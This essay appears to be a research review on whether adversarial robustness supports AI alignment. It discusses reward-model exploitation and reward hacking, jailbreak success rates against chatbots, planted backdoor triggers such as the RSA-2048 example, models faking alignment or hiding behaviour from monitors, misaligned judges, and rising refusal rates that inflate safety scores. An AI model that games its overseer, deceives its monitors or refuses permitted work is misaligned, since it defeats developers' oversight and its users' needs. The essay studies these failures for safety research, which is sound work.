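Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define adversarial alignment as how well an aligned model keeps to its "intended training objective" when someone alters its input. Carlini and colleagues had earlier used the term for evaluating aligned models on adversarial inputs. In both uses, the model is already aligned. The CoinRun agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin, so it has no intended objective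 to maintain. A reader who overlooks the word "aligned" could easily take a good result on adversarial alignment as evidence that the model has the right goal.

The general measure of robustness that Schwinn and colleagues give makes the omission clearer:

> δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

- f(x) is the model's output on the original input x.
- C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and x̃ is one of them.
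- d measures how much two outputs differ.

This formula does not include the intended output. If a model gives the same harmful answer to a request and to every altered version of it, δ* is zero, which is the best possible result.

Schwinn and colleagues devote much of their paper to this difficulty. They describe alignment and robustness as "inherently entangled" in current research on language models. For example, some robustness benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. But some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may reproduce such text without any attack. A poor score then reflects the developers' choice rather than instability under attack. They recommend that researchers test each kind of harm separately and work on smaller problems with measurable objectives.

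The word "alignment" adds to the confusion, since vision researchers such as Hoak and colleagues also use it for resemblance to human perception.

### Image recognition as alignment in miniature

Some researchers argue that attacks on image classifiers are a small version of the whole alignment problem. People can recognize a tortoise but can't write down how, so developers have to teach a machine the skill through labelled pictures. They would have to teach it human values in a similarly indirect way. In both cases, the machine's output may match people's judgments on almost every input that anyone tries. The remaining mismatches are too rare to find by chance, but a deliberate search can find one close to almost any input. Ordinary tests therefore make the system look better than it is. Image recognition also has established benchmarks, so it is convenient for testing solutions. These researchers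 often add that alignment will require solving adversarial examples anyway.

The analogy is persuasive about testing, because in both fields high average performance is weak evidence about the worst case. It fits goal misgeneralization less well. Adversarial examples are hard to find by chance, but moving the coin was enough to make the CoinRun agent fail. A better search for tiny changes to the training images would not have revealed that failure.

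Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, was more pessimistic about the same history. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he told alignment researchers that his field had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples and made very limited progress. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, had improved steadily until 2020 and then levelled off.

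Carlini also showed how badly researchers can misjudge a defence. He tested one from a leading security conference, which used a classifier that was 92% accurate on ordinary images. An attack is supposed to lower accuracy, but the attack that came with the defence raised it to almost 100%. He then changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

He argued that language models make all of this harder. An image classifier has the simple objective of giving the original label, but nobody has a formula that determines whether a text explains how to build a bomb. He said he could check a defence for image classifiers within two days but doubted anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

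He advised against choosing a version of alignment that includes the adversarial example problem. Whether alignment includes it depends on what people demand of a system. It clearly does if they demand that no prompt make a language model give dangerous instructions, but it may not if they demand that an agent pursue the intended goal in the situations it ordinarily meets. People can be deceived too, but they mostly manage because they don't go looking for inputs that would mislead them.

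Carlini gave a reason to study attackers even if nobody expects an attack. If someone trying to cause a failure can't, chance won't either. This argument is sound as long as the attacker can choose any input that chance might produce. An attacker who can only adjust pixels slightly has fewer options than a level designer who can put the coin anywhere.

### When training searches for the overseer's errors

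Many plans for alignment use a helper model to train or check a main system. The strongest argument for a link between robustness and alignment concerns the helper's robustness rather than the main system's. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the helper is the reward model, and the main system is the language model that learns from its scores.

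The main system's outputs are the reward model's inputs. Each score can be written as:

> score = true value + error

Training pushes the main system towards outputs that the overseer scores highly, whether the score reflects high value or a large error. It therefore acts as a search for inputs that the overseer scores too highly, even if the main system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

A simple example shows why an overseer with good average accuracy may not be enough. Suppose that the true value of a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores every response correctly except for one in 10,000. It gives those responses a score of 2, although they are worthless. If a system draws responses at random and keeps the one with the highest score, its chance of keeping a worthless one depends on how many it draws:

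| Responses drawn | Chance of keeping a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

The reward model's accuracy on random responses stays at 99.99%. Stronger optimization has a similar effect in language model training, although training is not literally a random search.

The FAR.AI researchers expected even a simple system to find such errors, based partly on evidence from the board game Go. They trained an opponent against the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human.

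They also rated how likely the main system is to exploit its helper under different plans, but stressed that the ratings were subjective. They rated the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a reward model, because training directly rewards the main system for fooling the reward model. They rated it as low to medium when the main system only imitates human demonstrations. Tools that check a finished system got the same rating, but the risk grows if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes.

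They were less worried about weaknesses in the main system. A system with the right goal would not necessarily be dangerous just because someone could trick it, although well-resourced attackers might still turn it against the people it serves.

One hope is that overseers will become robust as models grow. FAR.AI's later paper *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) only partly supports this. Language models trained on ordinary data gained little robustness from size, while adversarially trained ones became clearly more robust as they grew.

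### What happens to reward models under pressure

Later research on reward models supports the central mechanism. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap between the learned reward and the true reward grows with the strength of optimization, following a predictable formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that researchers can measure this gap by scoring the same outputs with a second reward model that was not used in training. If the first model's scores keep rising above those of the second, the system is probably exploiting peculiarities of the first. The second model only approximates true quality, so this method can miss errors that both models share.

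The exploited errors can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A language model trained on those scores is rewarded for apologizing even when no apology is called for.

Similar problems occur when the overseer judges reasoning. Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that language models trained on such scores achieved near-perfect rewards while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. Part of the gain in reward came from changes in style. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger reward models delayed this kind of degradation but did not prevent it.

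A better result on an ordinary test doesn't guarantee a better overseer. The 2026 survey discusses reward models that reason in writing before giving a score. They consistently did better on validation tests than reward models that scored directly, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used the reward models to train language models.

If the overseer's fragility causes these failures, making it more robust should reduce them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) tested this by training a language model to produce poor, unusual responses that received high scores, then adding them to the reward model's training data. The paper reports that this made the reward model more robust, reduced reward hacking and kept training stable for longer. The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), using a more robust reward model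 left the language models' responses about as good as before, or slightly better.

A reward model's robustness to input changes affects what the system trained with it learns. If the reward model scores apologies too highly, the training signal rewards an unintended behaviour, and correcting the reward model removes that reward.

### Can fresh feedback replace robustness?

Critics of the FAR.AI argument reply that developers need not leave the reward model unchanged while the main system exploits it. They can collect new human ratings during training, which creates a repeating cycle:

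1. The main system finds responses that the reward model overrates.
2. People see some of these responses in the next batch and give them low ratings.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on the new ratings, which corrects the error.
4. The main system trains on the corrected scores until it finds another error.

The reward model then only has to be accurate on the responses that the main system tends to give before the next ratings arrive, not on every possible response. On this view, poor robustness increases the number of ratings that training needs but does not make training fail.

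Developers also slow the search by penalizing the main system for moving too far from its starting point. Instead of the average score alone, they maximize:

> average score − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL measures how much the probabilities of their responses differ. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀, so π has less opportunity to reach responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. The penalty also limits how much π can improve.

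The FAR.AI researchers agree that fresh ratings help, but they worry that a system may find errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people as well. Training has already produced a robot that fooled people by appearing to grasp an object without doing so. More ratings from the same viewpoint would only have reinforced the mistake. The problem is worse for tasks too complex for people to judge, because people cannot supply the correction at all.

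How much feedback would be enough is an empirical question. A modest amount may do if the reward model learns a general lesson from each correction, but the amount needed could be impractical if people have to correct nearly every error individually. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining on new ratings slows the growth of the gap, but that each further round helps less. Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The survey describes similar degradation in direct preference optimization, which trains the main system on human comparisons without one.

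Critics also doubt that this kind of failure is dangerous. They argue that a language model that earns high scores with needless apologies or gibberish is mostly just less useful, and that its developers have a commercial reason to fix it. Those who are more concerned reply that rewarding the wrong behaviour may have effects that last after the reward is corrected. Brown and Young's maze agents make this somewhat plausible, because they still valued features of an earlier goal after further training on another. But those agents never exploited an overseer, so it is uncertain whether a habit learned through such exploitation would persist.

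The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people can keep correcting reward models, and less about whether those models are fragile. The case for robustness is strongest where human judgement is slow, expensive or unreliable.

### What a perfect overseer leaves open

Even if the reward model made no errors on any response, the main system could still learn the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the reward had no errors, and the agent still learned to move to the right.

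*Goal Misgeneralization* distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, in which the system exploits a flaw in the objective its designers gave it. A learned overseer's errors are flaws of that kind, so making the overseer more robust addresses only specification gaming. The overseer scores the situations that occur in training but does not determine which ones occur.

A perfect overseer would nevertheless make goal misgeneralization easier to tackle, because it could give the right score in a distinguishing situation, where developers cannot copy the label of a nearby example. Developers would still have to include such situations in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* makes a similar point about adversarial methods for choosing training environments, which may help to the extent that they introduce them.

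Developers could also keep the overseer running after training and block any output it judged very bad. This would not change the main system's goal, but it could prevent much of the harm from a wrong one. The overseer would have to predict an output's consequences, even if the main system had learned to get past it.

### Four questions for any such claim

These cases suggest four questions to ask when someone presents a robustness result as progress on alignment:

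- Which inputs did the researchers vary, and by how much?
- What did they count as correct, and who decided?
- Did they measure an output or a goal?
- Did they test a distinguishing situation?

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) claim that their adversarially trained reward models support the training of "better-aligned LLMs". They trained the reward models on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. An attack succeeded if it raised the rejected response's score above the preferred one's, or if inserting an unrelated sentence into the preferred response raised that response's score.

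For the question about inputs, the answer is edits and insertions in the text of a response. The attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits, which is a much larger allowance than in most certificates for text. Adversarial training helped against some attacks far more than others:

| Attack | Success against ordinary reward model | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits to characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
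| Token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted unrelated sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The success rates understate the improvement, because most successful attacks also needed more edits than before. But an attacker with enough attempts could still fool the reward model easily.

Tamber and colleagues counted the reward model as correct when it agreed with the recorded preference between two responses. They then trained language models on its scores and evaluated them by a different standard, the verdict of another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which compared their responses on 1,774 prompts from two benchmarks. Using a separate judge is a sensible precaution, because the judge may not favour a response that exploits the reward model. But the judge is also a learned model, and some of its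 errors may favour the same responses.

The judge preferred the model trained with the more robust overseer in 46.3% of comparisons and the model trained with the ordinary overseer in 42.6%, with ties in the rest. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The models trained with the more robust overseer also stayed closer to the starting model, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

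All of these measure outputs. They show which responses a judge prefers, but a model could produce the preferred response while pursuing any goal that calls for it. On ordinary requests, for example, a model that aims to inform its users will often write the same thing as one that aims to please them.

A request from someone who is mistaken and hopes for agreement would distinguish those two goals. The benchmarks may contain some requests like this, but Tamber and colleagues report overall preferences and did not set out to separate one goal from another. Their results support their statement that the reward models are "harder to exploit" much more strongly than they support the term "better-aligned".

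## Can adversarial training over a wider range of situations secure the goal?

People who see robustness and goal generalization as one problem have a good reply to the distinction between them. So far, every robust system with the wrong goal has been robust only within a narrow bound, such as a Euclidean distance of 0.64. But nothing in the idea of robustness requires a narrow bound. Suppose the attacker may choose any situation that could arise, and behaviour counts as correct only if it is what the developers want in that situation. A system that withstands every such attack pursues the intended goal wherever it ends up. Training for this kind of robustness means solving:

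> min over θ of { max over s in S of [ L(θ, s) ] }

θ stands for the model's parameters, as in ordinary adversarial training, but S is now the set of all situations that could arise. L(θ, s) measures how far the system's behaviour in situation s falls short of what the developers want. The CoinRun agent that always runs to the right would have a high loss, because S includes levels with the coin in the middle.

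The reply is correct, since the two properties are the same when S is this wide. But that does not make a result about small perturbations more informative about goals, because small perturbations cover very little of S. The wider training is also much less practical than ordinary adversarial training, because nobody can list every possible situation and new situations have no original label to reuse.

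### Acceptable behaviour on every input

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed making the problem easier by requiring a model to behave *acceptably* on every input but to perform well only on average. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) quotes his two conditions for a useful notion of acceptability. Developers should be able to be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. Making an honest mistake or failing to do anything interesting is acceptable, but deceiving the developers could count as unacceptable.

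An agent that gets lost in an unfamiliar level would meet this standard. An agent that runs past a coin might also meet it, since that harms nobody. Training that fully met the standard would therefore rule out the worst consequences of a wrong goal, but it would not guarantee that the system has the intended goal.

Hubinger gives three reasons why including acceptability in the reward may not be enough. It would secure acceptable behaviour only on average and only in situations like those in training. The model might also learn an objective that differs from the reward. A very advanced model might learn to appear aligned during training so that training does not change its real objective. Christiano therefore suggested adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that lead to unacceptable behaviour and the developers penalize the model for it.

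### A filter for injuries in stories

Christiano also proposed an experiment of this kind to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system designed to add a sentence to a story without injuring any characters. A language model read three sentences and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected the proposal if it seemed to introduce an injury. The unacceptable outcome was an injury that the classifier let through.

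Most adversarial training for text allows only small edits that supposedly leave the right answer unchanged. Here the attackers could write whatever they liked, and people judged whether the result described an injury. The researchers trained the classifier on three kinds of attack in turn:

1. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed. This added 1,492 training examples.
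2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate of injury. This added 4,904 examples.

They also set the classifier to accept a sentence only if it estimated the probability of injury to be below about 0.2%. At that setting it rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences, but human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

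| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary test passages | 2 | 2 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort an attacker needed. The remaining failures also seemed milder, although this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. The worst of the ten that fooled the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final one implied that someone's father was already dead. There were too few failures on ordinary passages to show any improvement.

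In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), the team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim and conceded that its original announcement had been too positive. Using the tool, one team member took about 40 minutes to write an explicit, gruesome description of an injury that the final classifier accepted. The classifier had not even learned to catch the kinds of attack it was trained on very well. With the cutoff at 50%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most of them described injuries.

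The post acknowledges that the classifier could miss an injury simply because it did not understand the passage, and that a larger model would probably have missed fewer. The experiment therefore tested competence much more than goals. The post recommends studying tasks in which only a capable system can cause the bad outcome, so that a system with the right incentives could easily avoid it.

### An adversary that picks the level

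*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does test goals. Its adversary chooses entire game levels and looks for those with the highest regret:

> regret = best reward achievable in the level − reward the agent earns there

Suppose an agent with a proxy goal earns a reward of 1 in 99% of levels and 0 in the other 1%, while an agent with the intended goal earns 1 in every level. If levels come up at random, the agent with the proxy goal loses 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could easily produce this agent. An adversary that looks for high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, would pick a level where the proxy fails, and there the agent loses 1.

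The paper's first theorem generalizes the random case. All rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop once an agent is within ε of the best average reward. As before, α and β are the shares of distinguishing levels in training and in deployment. On each distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can lose more than some amount C. If α is no larger than ε, some agent does well enough for training to stop but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than β × C there. If β is 0.95 and C is 0.5, for example, it loses more than 0.475. The theorem shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how likely this is.

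Training against the adversary has a different objective:

> min over π of { max over Λ of [ average regret of π in levels drawn from Λ ] }

Here π is the agent's policy, and Λ is any distribution of levels that the adversary might choose. The second theorem states that a policy within ε of this minimum loses at most ε in deployment, whatever proportion of the levels there are distinguishing. The proof is short:

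1. The policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy acts perfectly in every level and has no regret anywhere. The minimum is therefore zero.
2. The trained policy comes within ε of that minimum, so even the worst distribution for it gives an average regret of at most ε.
3. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's average regret there is also at most ε.

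The proof does not depend on which proxy the agent might learn, so developers do not need to guess it in advance. If the adversary falls short of the highest regret, the guarantee still holds but weakens in proportion to the shortfall. If the agent cannot observe the whole level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the bound grows to allow for it.

It matters that the adversary selects mazes for high regret rather than low reward. In some mazes, walls cut the agent off from its target, so every agent earns nothing. An adversary that selects for the lowest reward could keep choosing those mazes, and the agent would learn nothing about its goal. An adversary that selects for regret wouldn't favor them, because no agent could have done better and the regret is therefore zero. The paper shows that, for this reason, training against the lowest reward can still permit goal misgeneralization.

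### How the regret methods performed

The experiments used three tasks, in which a simulated mouse moved through small mazes. In each task, most training levels allowed a proxy goal to earn about as much reward as the intended one:

| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese usually elsewhere |
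| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart |
| Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They compared ordinary random sampling with two adversarial methods. Prioritized level replay samples levels at random, stores those where the agent seems to have the highest regret, and trains the agent on the stored levels. ACCEL also randomly edits stored levels to produce similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls, for example, but could not move the cheese out of the corner.

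Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus its current average reward there. For comparison, the researchers used an exact solver to calculate the best achievable reward, which is possible in simple mazes but rarely elsewhere.

With random sampling, agents in the corner and chest tasks pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and earned high proxy rewards in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills.

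The adversarial methods usually chose distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did. In the corner task, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. Random sampling failed at that share. ACCEL with the exact solver succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. In the two cheese tasks, the adversarial methods took about 80 minutes of computing per run, compared with about 40 for random sampling.

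The results fall short of the theorem in two ways. First, prioritized level replay can store only levels that come up in training, so it could not help when none of them were distinguishing levels. Its weaker versions also failed when such levels were very rare. ACCEL could succeed even with none, but only when the researchers allowed edits that created them.

The other shortfall occurred in the chest task, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling. Agents seldom earn a high reward by chance in levels with only three chests, so the highest recorded reward can be much too low. Suppose an agent could open all three chests, but it has never opened more than one and usually opens one. Its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is about 2. The adversary then passes over a level that would be useful for training. ACCEL's greater freedom to alter levels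 seems to have made the problem worse, because the biased estimates led it further from useful levels.

The paper argues that adversaries should improve along with the systems they train, since a more capable adversary would be better at finding or inventing rare situations with high regret. This is a reasonable hope, but the evidence comes from small mazes where a program calculates the reward exactly.

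For the proof to apply beyond the mazes, the adversary must be able to choose the kinds of situation that deployment will bring, regret must reflect the intended goal, and the system must act in deployment as it would in the same situation during training. The mazes met these conditions largely by design, but a system used in the world may not.

### The range has to include distinguishing situations

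If the same action is best under both the intended goal and the proxy goal in every situation the adversary can choose, the adversary cannot find a situation where an agent with the proxy goal has regret. An adversary choosing among CoinRun's original 100,000 training levels would have had this problem, since the coin was always at the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that once someone has identified situations that distinguish the two goals, developers can use simulators or models that generate environments to train the agent in them.

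Some situations are impossible to build in advance, such as future events that nobody can predict in detail. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe these situations instead of constructing them. He called such a description a pseudo-input. Adversarial training with pseudo-inputs is called "relaxed" because it makes the adversary's task easier. The description has to be specific. "An input that contains X" is allowed, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could be sure of behaving well on inputs that are defined as the ones where it fails.

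Hubinger suggested weighting each description by how likely it is to come true:

> chance that a deployment situation fits the description × chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does

A description with a 1% chance of fitting and a 20% chance of unacceptable behaviour would score 0.002. One with a one-in-a-million chance of fitting and a 90% chance of unacceptable behaviour would score less than 0.000001. Far-fetched descriptions therefore have little influence on training, so there is less need for strict rules about what the adversary may describe.

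The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody can run a model on a situation that exists only as a description. The overseer has to infer what the model would do, probably by inspecting its internal workings. Hubinger's proposal therefore depends on tools that make those workings intelligible, even if the model has learned to mislead them. The overseer is an enhanced version of the model itself, with people involved at least at the start, so a model that already behaves unacceptably may oversee itself badly. Hubinger suggests having an older version that developers trust check the newer one.

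Latent adversarial training offers a more practical way to look for failures without building the inputs that cause them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a network into two parts. The first, f, turns an input into activations, the numbers that the network passes between its layers. The second, g, turns the activations into an output. The attacker changes the activations instead of the input:

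> min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ] }

Here δ is a bounded change to the activations, and y is the correct output for the unaltered input x. Casper and colleagues reason that activations represent concepts more compactly than pixels or words do. An attack on the activations might therefore trigger a harmful behaviour even if nobody can find an input that does.

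To test this, they planted hidden responses to particular triggers in several networks, then trained the networks further without showing them the triggers. They measured how well each method combined accuracy on ordinary data with robustness. On photographs, latent adversarial training improved this combination by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, against 18 kinds of attack not used in training. On Redwood's injury passages, its advantage was only about 1%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, it removed the planted responses better than ordinary adversarial training did with one training dataset and worse with another.

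Some settings of both ordinary and latent adversarial training made the language model's planted responses stronger. Casper and colleagues found the latent kind less predictable than the ordinary kind, and sensitive to which layer the attacker changes. The size of a change to the activations is also hard to interpret.

The formula still uses the correct output for the original input, which further limits its use for goals. If a change to the activations made the CoinRun agent represent the coin as on its left, training would still reward it for stepping right. A change large enough to create a distinguishing situation could therefore teach the agent to ignore the coin. Latent attacks may expose failures that no one can trigger from outside, but they do not provide the correct output for a new situation.

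Google DeepMind's safety plan, which covers AI systems as capable as highly skilled people at most non-physical tasks, relies on training over a wider range of situations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) divides the training of an aligned model into three tasks: obtaining good judgements of its behaviour, using those judgements to train it, and working out which situations need such judgements. The paper calls work on the third task robust training. The main techniques are active learning (selecting the most informative new examples), automated adversarial training, and further training after deployment.

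Shah and colleagues doubt that developers could show wider adversarial training to be sufficient. A developer might argue that a system is safe because its training rewarded the intended goal. Shah and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization poses a significant challenge to this argument, because it is unclear how to demonstrate that training covered enough of the situations the system may meet. They expect some gaps to remain, so their plan includes a second line of defence that monitors the system and restricts what it can do, in case it is misaligned.

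### The overseer has to recognize the failure

Finding a distinguishing situation helps only if the overseer rewards the agent correctly there. Suppose an adversary moves the cheese away from the corner, but the overseer mistakenly gives full reward for reaching the corner. The agent with the proxy goal then has no measured regret, so the adversary moves on to another level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels and acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

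An adversary can also make an unreliable overseer more damaging. The adversary looks for situations where the system seems to perform badly, including those where the overseer mistakes good behaviour for bad. Training on these mistakes would push the system away from the intended goal.

In Redwood's experiment, people were able to supply the correct answers because they only had to read a few sentences and decide whether anyone was hurt. Even so, many of the contractors' attacks were borderline cases. Overseeing a system that writes complex software or proposes scientific theories may take more expertise than any one person has.

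DeepMind's plan addresses this by using AI systems to help people find flaws in a model's work. For example, two copies of a model could criticize each other's answers in front of a human judge. This kind of oversight takes too many resources to apply to every action, so AI judges that need fewer resources would handle most cases. Shah and colleagues say these judges are unlikely to generalize perfectly to arbitrary questions. They also cite evidence that the data needed for a given level of generalization can grow exponentially with the size of the input space. A judge should therefore recognize when it is unsure and refer the case to a more resource-intensive overseer, but language models are not consistently good at reporting their own uncertainty.

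A judge might also be misaligned and deliberately overlook bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues consider this easier to control, because a judge has to overlook a behaviour almost every time to protect it. If it reported the behaviour half the time, training would probably still discourage it. Developers can test a judge by slightly altering real examples so that they contain a known failure, then checking whether the judge reports it. This test can still miss a judge that overlooks failures only when some rare feature is present.

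### Good behaviour has to continue outside tests

A system that can distinguish training from deployment could behave well in every situation the adversary constructs and differently once deployed. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A model might behave unacceptably only when its input contains those factors. It could check them with a single multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them first, which no known method can do in practice. If someone published them after deployment, the trigger could appear at any time.

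Most such cues would be simpler. Hubinger points out that a model trained on a lot of web text could use the date. This is technically another case of an adversary whose range is too narrow, since it never constructs the situation "after deployment". But adding more varied situations does not help if the system can recognize all of them as tests. Relaxed adversarial training could help in principle, because the adversary can describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without having to find them.

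This can happen without the system planning to deceive anyone. The Redwood team suspected that much of its classifier's apparent improvement came from learning to spot signs of the contractors' attacks and becoming more cautious only when those signs were present. The team thought more rounds of attack and retraining might have forced the contractors to write passages that looked like ordinary ones. Casper and colleagues recount a 2024 finding that adversarial training could fail to remove hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into language models, and could even entrench them.

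Shah and colleagues warn that training a system against its own monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, so they suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

If a system cannot distinguish training from deployment, good behaviour in training becomes much stronger evidence. Hubinger considers a model with the same unknown chance of behaving unacceptably at every step, and starts by treating all values of that chance as equally likely. After *m* acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable step in *n* steps of deployment is:

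> n / (m + n + 1)

After a million acceptable steps in training, the risk of at least one unacceptable step would be about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million. Even under these favourable assumptions, developers would need far more training steps than deployment steps to keep the risk low. The calculation no longer applies once the system can detect any difference between training and deployment, and the date alone may be enough for it to tell them apart.

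## In language models, do resistance to hostile prompts and good conduct in new settings go together?

A language model that should not explain how to build a bomb has to refuse no matter how a user words the request. It also has to act as intended when an honest user gives it an unfamiliar job, such as repairing a kind of program it never saw in training. Someone rewording the bomb request is searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. The repair job involves no attacker, and any misconduct there comes from what the model learned in training.

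The certificates for word edits don't guarantee resistance to hostile prompts, because an attacker may write an entirely new prompt. But even a model that resisted every hostile prompt could cheat on the programming job, and a model could do the job honestly yet give in to a cleverly worded request.

### A failed attack proves little

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether chatbots trained to be harmless stay harmless under attack. They used existing methods to search for text that would make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase, changing up to 30 tokens in an otherwise harmless conversation. When those tokens came after the question, the stronger of two attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had no safety training, and 61% against LLaMA, which had learned to chat but not to avoid harm. Against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training, it succeeded 8% of the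 time.

The low figure for Vicuna may reflect weak attacks rather than good safety training. Carlini and colleagues also built test cases in which they knew that a successful hostile text existed, because they had found one by brute force, and the attacks failed on those cases too. Models that accept images as well as text were easy to attack, and altered images made them produce harmful text that their training normally prevented.

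Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained words from a list. This is a workable test of an attack, but a model can avoid every word on the list whatever its goal. They did not set out to test how models behave on unfamiliar tasks without an attacker.

### Training that improved both

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, measured both properties in models they trained at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether good conduct spreads the way bad conduct does in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations.

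The researchers chose 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one domain, along with criteria for a good response. For example, truthfulness in a health conversation might require correcting an unsupported medical claim, and caution in an engineering conversation might require installing a risky update in stages.

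The main experiment compared two models trained with the same amount of computation. The baseline trained only on OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning tasks. The other spent 95% of its training time on those tasks and 5% on the new conversations, where it was rewarded for showing the traits.

On fresh conversations of the same type, the second model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 evaluations from other work, on subjects such as deception, cheating, safety and health. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of them, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

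The reward mattered more than the conversations. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations when the researchers rewarded the traits, but on none when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness.

Another version used only health conversations for the 5%. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were significant. The largest gain the paper describes was on coding tasks designed to be impossible, where a model can appear to succeed only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Learning good medical habits alone would not explain that improvement.

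This is good evidence that conduct can carry over to new settings, and nobody had to attack the model during training to achieve it.

### How much of the gain is better conduct?

Some of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusing can be the right response to a harmful request, but it can also raise a safety score without improving how the model carries out a task.

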